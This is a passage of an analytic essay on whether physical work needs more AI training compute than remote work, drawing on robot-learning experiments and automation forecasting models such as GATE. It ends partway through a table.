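The figure in the middle row is close to some published values of T, but only by coincidence. The figure in the bottom row is nearly 15 orders of magnitude higher than Cotra's estimate for all of evolution. All three exponents come from the same small set of experiments, and the choice between them changes the result by more than 27 orders of magnitude.

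A good fit to the data can't show whether a robot will ever reach the target score. Lin and colleagues predicted that training with 1,191 combinations of place and object would raise the score for placing the mouse to 0.99. With 32 combinations the score was about 0.93, so a curve through those two points has an exponent of about −0.53. A second curve can include a constant of 0.01, for mistakes that more data can't remove, and still match the first at 1 and 32 combinations. Between 1 and 32 combinations, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.006. The statistical error in the measured score is about 0.03, so the experiment can't distinguish them. Yet only the curve without the constant ever reaches 0.99. Lin and colleagues left the constant out because they had only six data points. That was sensible for describing the data, but it makes the prediction unreliable.

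Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, Generalist roughly doubled its data, and the average failure rate on the three tasks fell from 36% to 1%. With the mean data exponent of −0.276, doubling the data should have reduced failures only to about 30%, and reaching 1% should have taken more than 400,000 times as much data. GEN-1 also had more compute, better training methods and practice by trial and error. In forecasting terms, better methods raise effective compute, but nobody knows by how many OOMs they raised it here.

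### Telling a compute limit from a data limit

The formula that Baniodeh and colleagues use for driving, which originally described language models, makes the problem clearer:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N multiplied by D. If D can't grow, a larger network reduces only the middle term, and the error can't fall below E + B / D^β. A developer with little data will therefore stop at a small network and a small training run, even if the task would ultimately need an enormous one, and so will a developer whose task is easy.

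Successes are better evidence about compute requirements than failures. If a robot does a task as well as a person after 10²³ FLOP of training, the task requires at most 10²³ FLOP with those algorithms. If the robot fails, the task doesn't necessarily require more compute, because the model may have lacked suitable data.

Data seems to be the main limit at present. Epoch AI points out that many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train much larger models, so they could have used more compute if they had expected it to help. Generalist's equipment can process 6.85 years of manipulation experience a day, so one pass through GEN-0's 270,000 hours of training data takes four and a half days. By the rough estimate above, using as much compute as GPT-6 Astra on GEN-1's data would take about 13,000 passes unless the network were much larger, and repeating the same recordings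 that often would be almost pointless.

*Zero-Shot to New Robots* (Dream Labs, 2026) explains that a household robot has to be useful before anyone will buy it and let it collect data, whereas people drove cars for other reasons and produced data along the way. Figure is trying to get around this problem by spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film themselves doing chores, according to *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success* (Koetsier, 2026). Index reportedly gains 35 minutes of recordings every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, it would match the size of GEN-1's dataset in ten days.

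But Figure has also committed $3.5 billion to computing power for Helix. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, that buys 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than three times the compute of GPT-6 Astra's training run. The company will presumably spread it over many runs. Figure evidently expects to need much more compute once it has the data. The compute requirement could therefore be high but not yet apparent because data is scarce.

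The distinction between compute and data is also less clear than the formula suggests, because compute can sometimes produce data. A simulator can generate as many attempts at a task as a developer has the compute to run, though robots trained in simulation often struggle in the real world. Physical Intelligence has reported that robot models, as they scale, become able to learn from videos of people, so a larger training run may also make more data usable.

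### What this implies for k

The successes show that some paid physical work needs little training compute. If the estimate for GEN-1 is about right, folding boxes with 99% reliability takes no more than 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 units. GPT-6 Astra used about 10²⁷ and completes only about a fifth of freelance projects to a professional standard, so many remote tasks probably need more compute than folding boxes does. This contradicts the idea that physical tasks as a group need the most compute. The successes are weak evidence about k, however, because k depends on the hardest tasks and robots have hardly attempted those.

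Even rough limits on k require strong assumptions. One is that the hardest remote task needs 10²⁹ FLOP, two OOMs more than GPT-6 Astra's training run, in line with the earlier extrapolation from the Remote Labor Index. If 10²³ FLOP were enough for any physical task once robots had better data, k would be −6. If the mean compute exponent held up to 99% reliability, the requirement would be 10^34.7 FLOP and k would be about +6.

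Both extreme values of k look unlikely. GEN-0's larger models kept improving after the smaller ones had stopped, which suggests that hard physical tasks will need larger training runs than today's. GEN-1 improved far too quickly for the curve that leads to +6. But neither result shows how much closer to zero k should be, and the experiments give no reason to prefer a range that excludes zero.

A better test would train robot models on the same very large dataset with, for example, 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and measure how often they succeed at difficult work in unfamiliar places. If the success rate stopped rising at 10²³ while more data still helped, the case for a high k would lose most of its experimental support. If the success rate kept rising through 10²⁷ but remained well below a skilled operator's, a positive k would become much more plausible.

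## Whether an AI that can do all remote work could also run a robot

The robot experiments leave room for a k of zero, and there is also an argument for a value near zero that doesn't rely on scaling curves. Remote work as a whole may already demand everything the brain contributes to physical work, so an AI that could do all of it would lack only a body. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives these premises:

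- Remote work is hard, because it includes jobs as different as mechanical engineering and animation.
- Doing all of it takes spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and continual learning.
- A system with those skills can operate machinery once someone gives it actuators, the motors and grippers that move things.

Binder adds that machines are already capable enough. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. The definition of a remote task leaves out robot control, so Binder is predicting that skills learned on a computer carry over to a robot. If steering such machines counted as remote work, Binder's conclusion would be true by definition.

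The premise about real-time control is the weakest, because much remote work doesn't have to keep pace with events. An animator can spend an afternoon on two seconds of movement, and an engineer can stop to think partway through a drawing without spoiling it. Some remote work, such as interpreting a live conversation, does have to keep pace, but a half-second delay rarely ruins it. Continual learning may matter more. A person operating an excavator for the first time is clumsy but improves with practice, and an AI that learns new remote jobs through practice might learn to operate a machine the same way.

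Binder thinks current AI is far from being able to do all remote work, so current AI's failures with robots can't refute the argument that an AI with that ability could also run a robot. Those failures can still show which skills carry over to robots and whether robot control improves as general models improve.

### One system or two

The conclusion that an AI able to do all remote work could also run a robot has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the system that does the remote work can also control the robot without further training. The compute used to train it for remote work is then also enough for physical work such as plumbing, so k is zero or negative. In the weak version, the system quickly trains another system to control the robot, or developers train the original system further.

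The weak version is easier to defend, because much of a robotics engineer's job is remote work, such as writing control software, building simulations and setting up training runs. An AI that can do every remote task can do all of that. But human engineers have worked on dexterous robots for decades without building one that can do a plumber's job. An AI that only matched their skill would need to work much faster, or in far greater numbers, to succeed quickly.

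Further training has to be enormous to raise k by much. If developers start with a model that can do the hardest remote task and continue training it until it can do the hardest physical one, then

k = log₁₀(1 + further training / original training)

Suppose the original training took 10²⁹ FLOP. Adding 10²⁷ FLOP, about as much as GPT-6 Astra's whole training run, gives a k of 0.004. Adding 10²⁹ FLOP instead gives a k of 0.3, and k reaches 1 only if the further training takes nine times as much compute as the original. The formula assumes that suitable practice data exist, and it leaves out the compute used to simulate them. Gathering the data could take years, so physical work could be automated later than remote work even if k is almost zero.

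### Reasons to expect a delay

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, gives several reasons to expect AI to automate cognitive tasks before physical ones. Cognitive tasks are less varied, especially in fields such as AI research. People also leave many more records of how they do them, including documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. Purely virtual tasks also avoid many real-world complications.

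Forethought also estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so in a year or less. The slower improvement in robots would mainly slow the growth of physical production once robots take over. It has little effect on k, which compares an AI system with a person using the same robot. Variety and scarce data matter more for k because they affect how hard the skill is to learn.

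*Teach and Grow* (2026) explains why robot data are so scarce. Language models could be trained on books, code and web pages that people had already written for other reasons, but a record of what a robot saw, how it moved and what happened next doesn't exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. This is especially a problem for the strong version, because a system trained only for remote work would have been trained on few such records.

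Erdil's evolutionary argument also implies a delay in automating dexterous jobs. If it's right, dexterity is largely separate from the skills Binder lists, so an AI could explain exactly why a bolt has seized but still strip its thread when trying to remove it.

### General models at the controls

Since September 2026, several groups have let GPT-6 Astra control robots directly. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it camera images and asked it for a target position for each gripper, which ordinary software converted into joint movements. They did not train it on robot data for the test. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials on the 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark. The best of 40 specialised robot models scored 19.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% with the same controls as Astra.

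The average conceals very large differences between tasks. The table shows some of the most extreme.

| Simulated task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised robot model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push a T-shaped block into position | 60% | 0.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Sort objects according to an instruction | 30% | 0.7% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59.3% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0% | 58.7% |

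GPT-6 Astra presumably knows the rules of tic-tac-toe, so its failures there probably come from handling the pieces. In a mahjong task, it picked out the right tile in at least one trial but never completed the task. The best robot model succeeded 90% of the time.

Precise work doesn't seem to need more training compute than GPT-6 Astra used. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 was trained with about 1/16,000 as much, yet it did slightly better on the benchmark's precision tasks (5.5% vs. 4%) and clearly better on its long ones (14.7% vs. 8.3%). Practice probably explains the difference, since the RoboDojo version of π0.5 was presumably fine-tuned on these tasks. These results count against the strong version of Binder's conclusion, but they aren't evidence for a high k.

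Results on real robots are similar. Zhang, Wang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests after GPT-6 Astra repeatedly issued unsafe movement commands and damaged equipment. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models on a real two-armed robot, with six tasks and at most 40 actions per trial. The best models earned 45% to 48% of the available points, mostly for partial progress, and seldom finished a task. The five strongest stacked bowls in at least 70% of trials. But when the task was to stand bottles up, the robot could barely reach them, and no model got two upright in 180 attempts.

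The record score in these tests doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That pace can't last, because one more doubling from 48% would nearly reach the maximum. The trend is also short, and GPT-6 Astra graded the trials, including its own. Still, Binder's argument predicts rapid improvement in general models, so the results give it some support, unless developers had added robot data to the training without disclosing it.

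*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a follow-up to an earlier test in which Anthropic's Claude helped people operate a robot dog. The newer models did better, which Benzinga attributes to general scaling rather than work on robotics, but they still couldn't move a beach ball precisely.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined where individual actions go wrong. GPT-6 Astra had to state the purpose of each action, and the same model then judged the result. Its judgments of success matched human labels 79% of the time, and over 90% after the annotators reconsidered the disagreements. Across 12 benchmarks, grasping was the most common failure. About three in five failed grasps went wrong just as the gripper closed, often because it was slightly too high or too far to one side.

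Only 0.2% of failed actions involved an object, category or order other than the one the model had just named. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because an action counts as a success if the model announces that it will press the wrong key and then presses it. But the model corrected 58% of its failures later in the same trial, so it can evidently use feedback.

### Touch, force and reaction time

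Text and video contain little information about what a hand feels, so skills learned from them should be hardest to transfer to tasks that depend on touch. But some sensors turn touch into pictures by recording how a soft surface deforms against an object. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the model received such pictures and one to three demonstrations of each task. On one set of simulated tasks, it succeeded 76% of the time without touch and 94% with it, compared with 71% for the best specialised model. Touch raised its success rate at pulling out a key from 30% to 90%.

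On a second set, touch made almost no difference overall, though the model again beat the specialists. It judged weight poorly, getting 40% correct with touch and 50% without, while the best specialist got 89%. Most tasks had only ten test scenes, so the difference between 40% and 50% is not meaningful, but the gap to 89% is probably real. The ability to read an unfamiliar sensor therefore seems to transfer quite well when the information is visible in a picture, and less well when it isn't.

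Force is harder to assess because the usual controls barely let a model control it. In the tests by Leet and colleagues, a model could choose where a gripper went and how wide it opened, but not how hard it pushed. That may have contributed to one failure in which a gripper squeezed the curved lid of a pen and shot it out of reach. Without touch, GPT-6 Astra still succeeded in more than three-quarters of trials on the two sets of tasks that Yang and colleagues used. Du and colleagues found that when an action failed on those tasks, the main problem was that the model brought a part to the right place but didn't line it up precisely. Across all 12 benchmarks, the model recovered from only about a third of such errors.

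Reaction time is the most serious difficulty for the strong version. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that learned to control robots by reasoning before each move. When it reasoned for about 860 tokens per round instead of 3,230, it was less than a third as successful. A robot has no time for either amount of reasoning when a glass is slipping from its grip. Some benchmarks don't measure this problem because the simulation pauses while the model reasons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe one trial in which they had GPT-6 Astra pick an object from a moving conveyor, and it missed.

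Faster chips would help, but developers already get around the problem by having a large, slow model interpret the scene and a small, fast one move the robot. Figure's Helix is built this way, and its small network issues 200 commands a second. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 RoboDojo trials, both alone and with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on the tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 26% of trials alone and in 48% with π0.5, which supplied 86% of the combined system's control steps.

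### Whether a general model could train the controller

People trained the π0.5 that helped GPT-6 Astra, so that result doesn't show that an AI could have produced its own controller. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Aggarwal and Welleck had Claude Opus 5.5 build 25 simulations of physical work, including welding and chemical titration, while other copies of the model checked the physics for errors. Three general models then tried to control the simulated robots. Even with three hours per attempt, none of them completed any of the 25 test tasks, and the best completed 32% of an easier set.

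For two simulated tasks involving a gift box, the researchers instead had Claude write programs to control the robot. The programs could read the exact positions of objects from the simulator. Training on their successful runs raised the success rate of π0.5, which received only camera images and the robot's own state, from 0% to 53%. This is a very small example of the weak version of Binder's conclusion, since it covers only two tasks and started from a robot model that people had already trained.

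*CaP-X* (March 2026) reported that no general model could match human experts at writing a robot program on the first attempt. *ACE-CaP-0* (November 2026) described a coding agent that improved its programs by trying them on a real robot. The finished programs carried out eight tasks without help from the agent or a person. But while it was learning, the agent could ask people for demonstrations, which its developers found more useful than relying heavily on simulation.

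A general model can also be the starting point for the controller. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang et al., 2026) compared robot models trained from random parameters with models trained from a network that had already learned to relate images to text. Starting from the pretrained network raised success from 20% to 50% on simulated household tasks for a humanoid, and from 67% to 92% on simpler tabletop tasks. In *RynnVLA-001* (2025), a model that started from random parameters almost always failed, though it had only five trials per task and setting. Pretraining on images helped, and first-person videos helped further.

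However, a better general model doesn't always make a better robot controller. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted nine pretrained models to robot control and found that scores on general tests poorly predicted how well the models controlled robots. The main weakness was in image processing rather than language. Robot data also seem to add something that general pretraining lacks. In *ThinkingVLA* (2026), a model did worse without pretraining on robot movements, even with extra examples of the target tasks.

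These comparisons involve small models, usually with no more than 10 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about a system that can do all remote work. They do support treating robot training as an addition to general training, as the formula for k does. The reasoning model trained in simulation supports this too. It reached 75% on two kinds of RoboDojo task, and its scores on nine general benchmarks didn't change measurably. Developers may therefore be able to add physical skills to a general model without retraining its other abilities.

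The missing practice could come from fleets of robots as well as from simulators. A thousand arms that each attempt a grasp every ten seconds would make 8.6 million attempts a day. At the error rate in the earlier grasping example, a single arm would drop an item about every 28 hours. The fleet would drop one every 100 seconds, which would make rare failures in short tasks fairly easy to study.

A fleet of robots is less useful when mistakes take a long time to appear. A thousand robots could seal a thousand pipe joints in an hour, but it would still take a week to find out which ones drip. A simulator could cover that week in minutes if it modeled the seal accurately, but developers would first have to check the model against real joints. For such tasks, an AI that was already excellent at remote work might still need months or years of physical trials, even if training took little compute.

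## Ways to set physical tasks apart in a model

Machines might take over physical work later than remote work because training takes more compute, because there is too little robot data or too few robots, or because robots have to react faster than a large network can run. Each reason calls for a different change to a model of automation. A modeller can also leave physical tasks out altogether.

| Representation | What it assumes | What holds physical work back |
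| --- | --- | --- |
| One scale, with physical tasks at the top | Every physical task needs more training compute than every remote task | The size of the largest training run |
| Separate distributions | Physical tasks have their own range of training requirements, which may overlap with the remote range | The size of the largest training run, if k is positive |
| An extra input | Training requirements are equal (k = 0) | Robot data or the number of robots |
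| A runtime limit | A robot must respond within milliseconds on limited power | The chips a robot can carry or reach in time |
| Remote tasks only | Nothing about physical tasks | Not modelled |

### One scale or two distributions

To give physical tasks their own distribution, a modeller splits the automation function in two:

f(C) = (1 − w) × f_remote(C) + w × f_physical(C)

Here f(C) is the share of all tasks AI can do at effective compute C, f_remote and f_physical are the shares within each group, and w is the fraction of tasks that are physical. The hardest remote task needs effective compute T_remote, and the hardest physical task needs T_remote × 10^k. Full automation comes when C passes T, the larger of the two. A positive k therefore raises T by k OOMs, but a negative k leaves it unchanged because the hardest remote tasks are then automated last.

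Suppose half of all tasks are physical, and compute requirements are spread evenly from 10³⁰ to 10³⁴ FLOP for remote tasks and from 10³² to 10³⁶ FLOP for physical tasks, so k is 2. The last column of the table shows a single straight line from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ FLOP for comparison.

| Effective compute (FLOP) | Remote tasks | Physical tasks | All tasks | Single straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
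| 10³⁰ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10³² | 50% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| 10³³ | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 10³⁴ | 100% | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 10³⁶ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The column for all tasks is itself an automation function, a line with two bends. A modeller could use it on a single scale and get the same total at every level of compute, and *GATE* can use any function from compute to automation. As long as both groups depend on the same C and the rest of the model treats all tasks alike, using two distributions does not change the total and only adds labels showing which tasks are physical.

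Putting all physical tasks at the top of one scale is a much stronger claim. On the straight line in the table, remote tasks would fill the lower half and be finished at 10³³ FLOP, so k would be 3. This is equivalent to giving remote and physical tasks distributions that don't overlap, but the real distributions almost certainly do. GEN-1 probably needed no more than 10²⁴ FLOP to learn to fold boxes, while GPT-6 Astra, with about 10²⁷ FLOP, still fails at most freelance projects.

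This representation also makes k depend on how much physical work there is. On *GATE*'s straight line, physical tasks at the top would take up k = Δ × w / (1 − f₀) OOMs, where w is the physical share of tasks, Δ is 5.9 and f₀ is 10% by default. Epoch AI used the language model GPT-4o to label the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. If the other 66% are physical, k is about 4.4. The same essay cites a study by Dingel and Neiman in which jobs that people can do entirely from home account for 46% of US wages. Using the remaining 54% as w would make k about 3.6. But k shouldn't change, because fitting a pipe is equally hard to learn in both cases. Both values of w are also too high for sensorimotor work, since they include receptionists and others who mainly have to be present.

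With separate distributions, a modeller can change w without changing k. Korinek and Suh do something similar for research by giving its tasks their own distribution of complexity, on the same automation index as production tasks. They suggest that groups such as routine cognitive workers could also have their own distributions, but don't model this.

Separate distributions are necessary if algorithms for remote and physical tasks improve at different rates. If the efficiency of learning remote tasks triples every year while the efficiency of learning physical tasks only doubles, the gap between the two efficiencies widens by 0.18 OOMs a year. A physical task that starts out needing half an OOM less compute than some remote task will need more after about three years. A single scale can't represent this because it fixes the order of the tasks. The modeller needs two measures of effective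 compute, each with its own rate of algorithmic progress, and has to state which year k refers to.

The labels also matter when a model calculates wages or output. By default, *GATE* lets displaced workers move freely to any task that AI can't yet do. If the remaining tasks are mostly physical, a displaced lawyer can immediately work as a competent roofer in the model. *GATE* also uses the same number for every pair of tasks to represent how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin wonder how anyone would estimate that number for trimming a hedge and driving a bus.

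### Robot data and robots as separate inputs

If scarce data is holding robots back, a modeller can give physical tasks the same training compute requirements as other tasks and add a data requirement. The simplest rule is that AI can do a physical task once the largest training run meets the task's compute requirement and the stock of suitable data meets its data requirement. This rule is probably too strict, because in the scaling formula for driving, a larger network can partly make up for missing data.

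Epoch AI lists *GATE*'s omission of data as a limitation that could make its timelines too optimistic. It expects this to be especially serious for tasks that involve a body or physical experiments, where data are costly to gather. A data requirement also fits the evidence from robot learning better than a high k does, because developers with plenty of compute still train small robot models.

The two explanations differ in how compute growth affects the delay. If physical tasks are automated later because of a positive k, faster compute growth shortens the delay. If they are automated later because of a lack of data, faster growth makes little difference unless compute can produce data through simulation. A model with the wrong explanation could fit what robots can do today but mispredict the delay once compute grows faster or slower than expected.

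The number of robots is a separate limit on how much work AI does, not on what it can do. If there are a million copies of an AI system that can do plumbing but only 10,000 suitable robots, there are 10,000 robot plumbers. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), output depends on machines, including robots, and on the instructions that people or AI give them. Machines and instructions are complements, so better AI can't fully make up for a shortage of robots. This result doesn't depend on a higher training requirement for physical work.

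Korinek and Suh analyse a similar delay for computer chips. In one of their extensions, equipment made for one task can't be used for another, and nobody can invest in it until machines are able to do the task. If a large group of tasks suddenly becomes automatable, people therefore keep doing all of them at first. All new investment then goes into the missing equipment until it earns no more than other kinds, which happens only after it has replaced the last of those workers. If the equipment were robots instead of chips, plumbers would keep their jobs for years after the software was ready. But the assumption that nobody can invest early is too strict for robots, because companies are already building them before the software is good enough.

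*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) goes further and gives each kind of work its own equipment, pairing robots with routine labour and AI chips with cognitive labour. Robots lose 5% of their value a year and chips lose 18%. Each pairing also has its own automation curve, and the one for robots starts earlier and rises more slowly. Moravec's paradox suggests the reverse order, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because machines took over many repetitive factory tasks long before language models existed, and the hard physical tasks that determine k are mostly not routine.

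A robot requirement could also interact with a data requirement, because robots in use collect data. A modeller who includes both has to decide how much data each robot contributes and how useful that data is for other tasks, and nobody has good estimates of either.

### Limits on runtime compute

*GATE* measures runtime compute as a yearly total, which doesn't capture the need to respond in time. Its hardest task takes 10²⁴ FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second if the work is spread evenly. By Epoch AI's figures, an NVIDIA H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the task would need 32 of them. At up to 700 watts each, they would draw up to about 22 kilowatts, far too much for a battery-powered robot. In a data centre, the same chips could serve several remote workers in turn, and an answer that came a minute late would usually still be useful.

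A model can represent this by limiting how much of *GATE*'s bonus for extra runtime compute a physical task can use. The full bonus is five extra OOMs of runtime compute, which replace 2.5 OOMs of training compute. A robot that can use only one of the five loses two of those 2.5 OOMs, so it needs 100 times as much training compute as a remote system at the same place on the scale, just as it would if k were 2.

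This disadvantage shrinks as chips improve, unlike a fixed k. If a robot could carry chips that did 100 times as much computation on the same power, it could use three extra OOMs, and the loss would fall from two OOMs of training compute to one. A modeller who treated the loss as permanent would therefore predict too late a date for physical automation.

Developers can also avoid much of the runtime limit by pairing a large network with a small one, as Figure does in Helix. In Google DeepMind's version, the large model runs in the cloud and updates its plans every 250 milliseconds, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Gemini Robotics*, a podcast interview with two of the company's researchers. In tests with humanoid and four-legged robots, Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an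 already trained controller. In such a system, the tightest runtime limit applies only to the controller, so applying it to the large model as well would exaggerate the difficulty.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* distinguishes physical tasks from cognitive ones only by the runtime compute they require. Its numerical example assumes that replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ FLOP for a cognitive task and 10²¹ FLOP for a physical one. With compute growing by about 22% a year, AI takes over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical task after 92.

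Those dates are not reliable. The paper cites 10¹¹ to 10¹³ FLOP per second for language models and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for robots, so the gap could be anything from two to seven orders of magnitude, and the example uses seven. The robot figures also include detailed physics simulation, which developers mostly use for training. The example also treats the paper's figure for the world's AI computing capacity, 10²² FLOP per second, as a yearly total. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the correct total is about 3 × 10²⁹. With that correction alone, there is enough compute for the cognitive task from the start and for the physical task after about six years.

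### Dating remote work alone

Leaving physical tasks out is the simplest choice, and it works well if the forecaster says so. One essay by an author at Epoch AI gives a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, which excludes physical jobs such as plumbing. A reader who takes this as a date for full automation implicitly assumes that k is at most zero and that nothing else delays robots.

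A model of the whole economy can't easily ignore physical work, because the value of automated remote work depends on the physical work that people still do. The Epoch AI essay on remote work therefore treats remote and non-remote labour as separate inputs and automates only the remote part. It assumes that AI multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and that half the displaced people move to other work. US output then roughly doubles if the two kinds of work substitute poorly for each other, and grows more than tenfold if they substitute very well. These results require no assumptions about how robots learn.

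*GATE* has an optional feature that lets users cap the share of tasks that AI will ever do. The cap represents investors who doubt that AI can automate everything, but a user could also set it at 34% to stand for remote work. Epoch AI's documentation shows the capped curves following the ordinary one until they reach their limits, so remote work would be finished at about 10^32.1 FLOP, the same as if physical tasks filled the top of the scale. Leaving physical tasks out properly requires a separate estimate of T for remote tasks.

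### Why *GATE* leaves the distinction out

In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI acknowledged that the model lets disembodied AI replace people in every task, although in practice AI would probably need robots. It gave this as one cause of some unrealistic results. With the default settings, for example, the model immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into developing AI.

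The *GATE* paper calls the difference between cognitive and manual tasks "particularly consequential", but leaves it out because including it would take too much computation and because measurements of physical tasks and robot production are lacking.

The extra computation is a weak reason not to set physical tasks apart if the only change is to add a second distribution. The combined function is still a line with a few bends, and the model would have no new quantities to track. Adding a stock of robots would take more computation, because solving the model would mean finding how much to invest in robots at every point in time. An author at Epoch AI describes *GATE* as having over forty parameters and being solved by a "clunky variant of gradient descent", a method that improves a solution step by step, so reluctance to make the model harder to solve is understandable.

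The lack of measurements is a better reason, though it applies to only some of the inputs. Epoch AI's labelling of job tasks gives a rough value for w. A second distribution doesn't require figures on robot production, but it does require k, which nobody has measured.

Epoch AI published two outside reviews of *GATE*, and neither includes a request to model physical tasks separately. The economist Ben Golub comes closest in his review. He thinks macroeconomists would prefer to describe tasks as the result of ideas combined with "specific types of physical capital", which would allow for a robot that can only do certain jobs. He also warns that the model's conclusions might not hold if the degree to which people and machines complement each other varies across the economy.

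The other reviewer, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, was more interested in how AI would speed up its own development. He asked whether AI could substantially change how fast companies build chip factories. Building a factory involves a lot of physical work, so the answer partly depends on robots, although he didn't make that connection. If k is high, compute might also grow more slowly than a model with a single scale predicts.

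Benzell and Fradkin point out that full automation in *GATE* includes the work of someone who mines diamonds by hand, so all the robots needed for such work would have to exist. Benzell calls the physical side of these tasks "under-thought", because the world would need to replace most of its present equipment with a completely different kind. Fradkin compares this with the slow replacement of petrol cars by electric ones. Their objection is mainly about the supply of robots, so a higher training requirement wouldn't answer it.

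*GATE*'s documentation places all tasks on one scale. Models that separate physical tasks from other tasks, such as *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, don't estimate how much more training compute physical tasks need.

### Whether another parameter adds false precision

A modeller might reasonably object that k would make the results look more exact without making them more accurate. *GATE* already has dozens of uncertain inputs, and Greenblatt complained that he often couldn't tell how much the factors it modelled mattered. When Fradkin lowered the effective FLOP gap from 55% to 40%, the predicted surge in economic growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He found this suspicious, since "no one has a clue" what the right value is. No one knows the right value of k either, and its plausible range is wider. If a future version of *GATE* came with a default k of 1.5, people would probably quote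 it as a finding.

Leaving k out of a model amounts to setting it to zero if T comes from an estimate for remote work, because the date the model gives for automating plumbing can then only be right if k is zero or negative. If T already covers physical tasks, the date for full automation may be right, but the model can't show how much earlier remote work will be fully automated.

The uncertainty exists whether or not the model has a parameter for it. A forecaster can avoid false precision by giving results for several values of k, including zero and a negative value, without choosing a default. That adds little complexity, since k and w are the only new numbers if the two distributions have the same shape.

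The objection is harder to answer for more detailed models. A model that includes robot data needs a data requirement for each task, a forecast of how fast data will accumulate and a rule for how far compute can replace data. One that also includes robots needs their cost, lifespan and production rate. These inputs may well describe the real obstacles better than k does, but there is currently so little evidence for their values that a modeller could produce almost any delay by adjusting them.

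## How the choice moves the date of full automation

A physical offset of k OOMs delays full automation by the time the largest training run takes to grow by k OOMs:

delay in years = k / growth of effective compute in OOMs a year

This assumes that the hardest remote task keeps its requirement. If k is zero or negative, there is no delay.

| Growth (OOMs a year) | What the rate illustrates | Delay if k = 1 | Delay if k = 3 | Delay if k = 6 |
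| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Scaling stalls | 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| 0.5 | Human investment alone, as estimated in 2023 | 2 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| 1.25 | The same, sped up 2.5-fold by AI | 0.8 years | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 1.0 | 2026, algorithms improve twofold a year | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
| 1.2 | 2026, algorithms improve threefold a year | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
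| 1.7 | 2026, algorithms improve tenfold a year | 0.6 years | 1.8 years | 3.5 years |

Davidson estimates that effective compute would grow by 0.5 OOMs a year without help from AI. In his simulations, growth is about 2.5 times as fast when AI does part of the research and adds to economic output. In the stalled case, effective compute grows by about 60% a year. The 2026 rates all include fivefold yearly growth in physical compute. Every row is an illustration, since any of these growth rates may not last.

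The value of k in the formula must also be the one for the year in which AI finishes automating remote work. If algorithms for remote tasks improve threefold a year and algorithms for physical tasks only twofold, a k of 3 today becomes almost 3.9 in five years. Effective compute for physical tasks then grows by only 1.0 OOMs a year, so the delay is 3.9 years instead of 2.5.

### Growth after remote work is finished

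The delay begins when AI can do the hardest remote task, so its length depends on how fast effective compute grows from then on. That growth could be much slower than today's. In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute at first grows by 0.7 OOMs a year, partly because the largest training run takes a rising share of the world's AI chips. Once that share stops rising, growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. With a k of 3, the delay would be 4.3 years at the higher rate and 7.5 years at the lower one.

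The 2026 rates could fall in a similar way. If training compute grew only as fast as the supply of chips, 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow by about 0.9 OOMs a year, and the delay for a k of 3 would be 3.4 years. If physical compute stopped growing altogether and algorithms kept improving at that rate, the delay would be 6.3 years.

On the other hand, AI that can do all remote work can do most research on algorithms and much of the research on chips. The rate of 1.25 probably understates how much this could help, because the 2.5-fold speed-up is an average over the rise from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, and most of the acceleration comes near the end. The next table gives the median doubling times in Davidson's simulations and converts them to OOMs, leaving out growth in spending.

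| Time before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | FLOP per dollar doubles every | Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | Combined growth (OOMs a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
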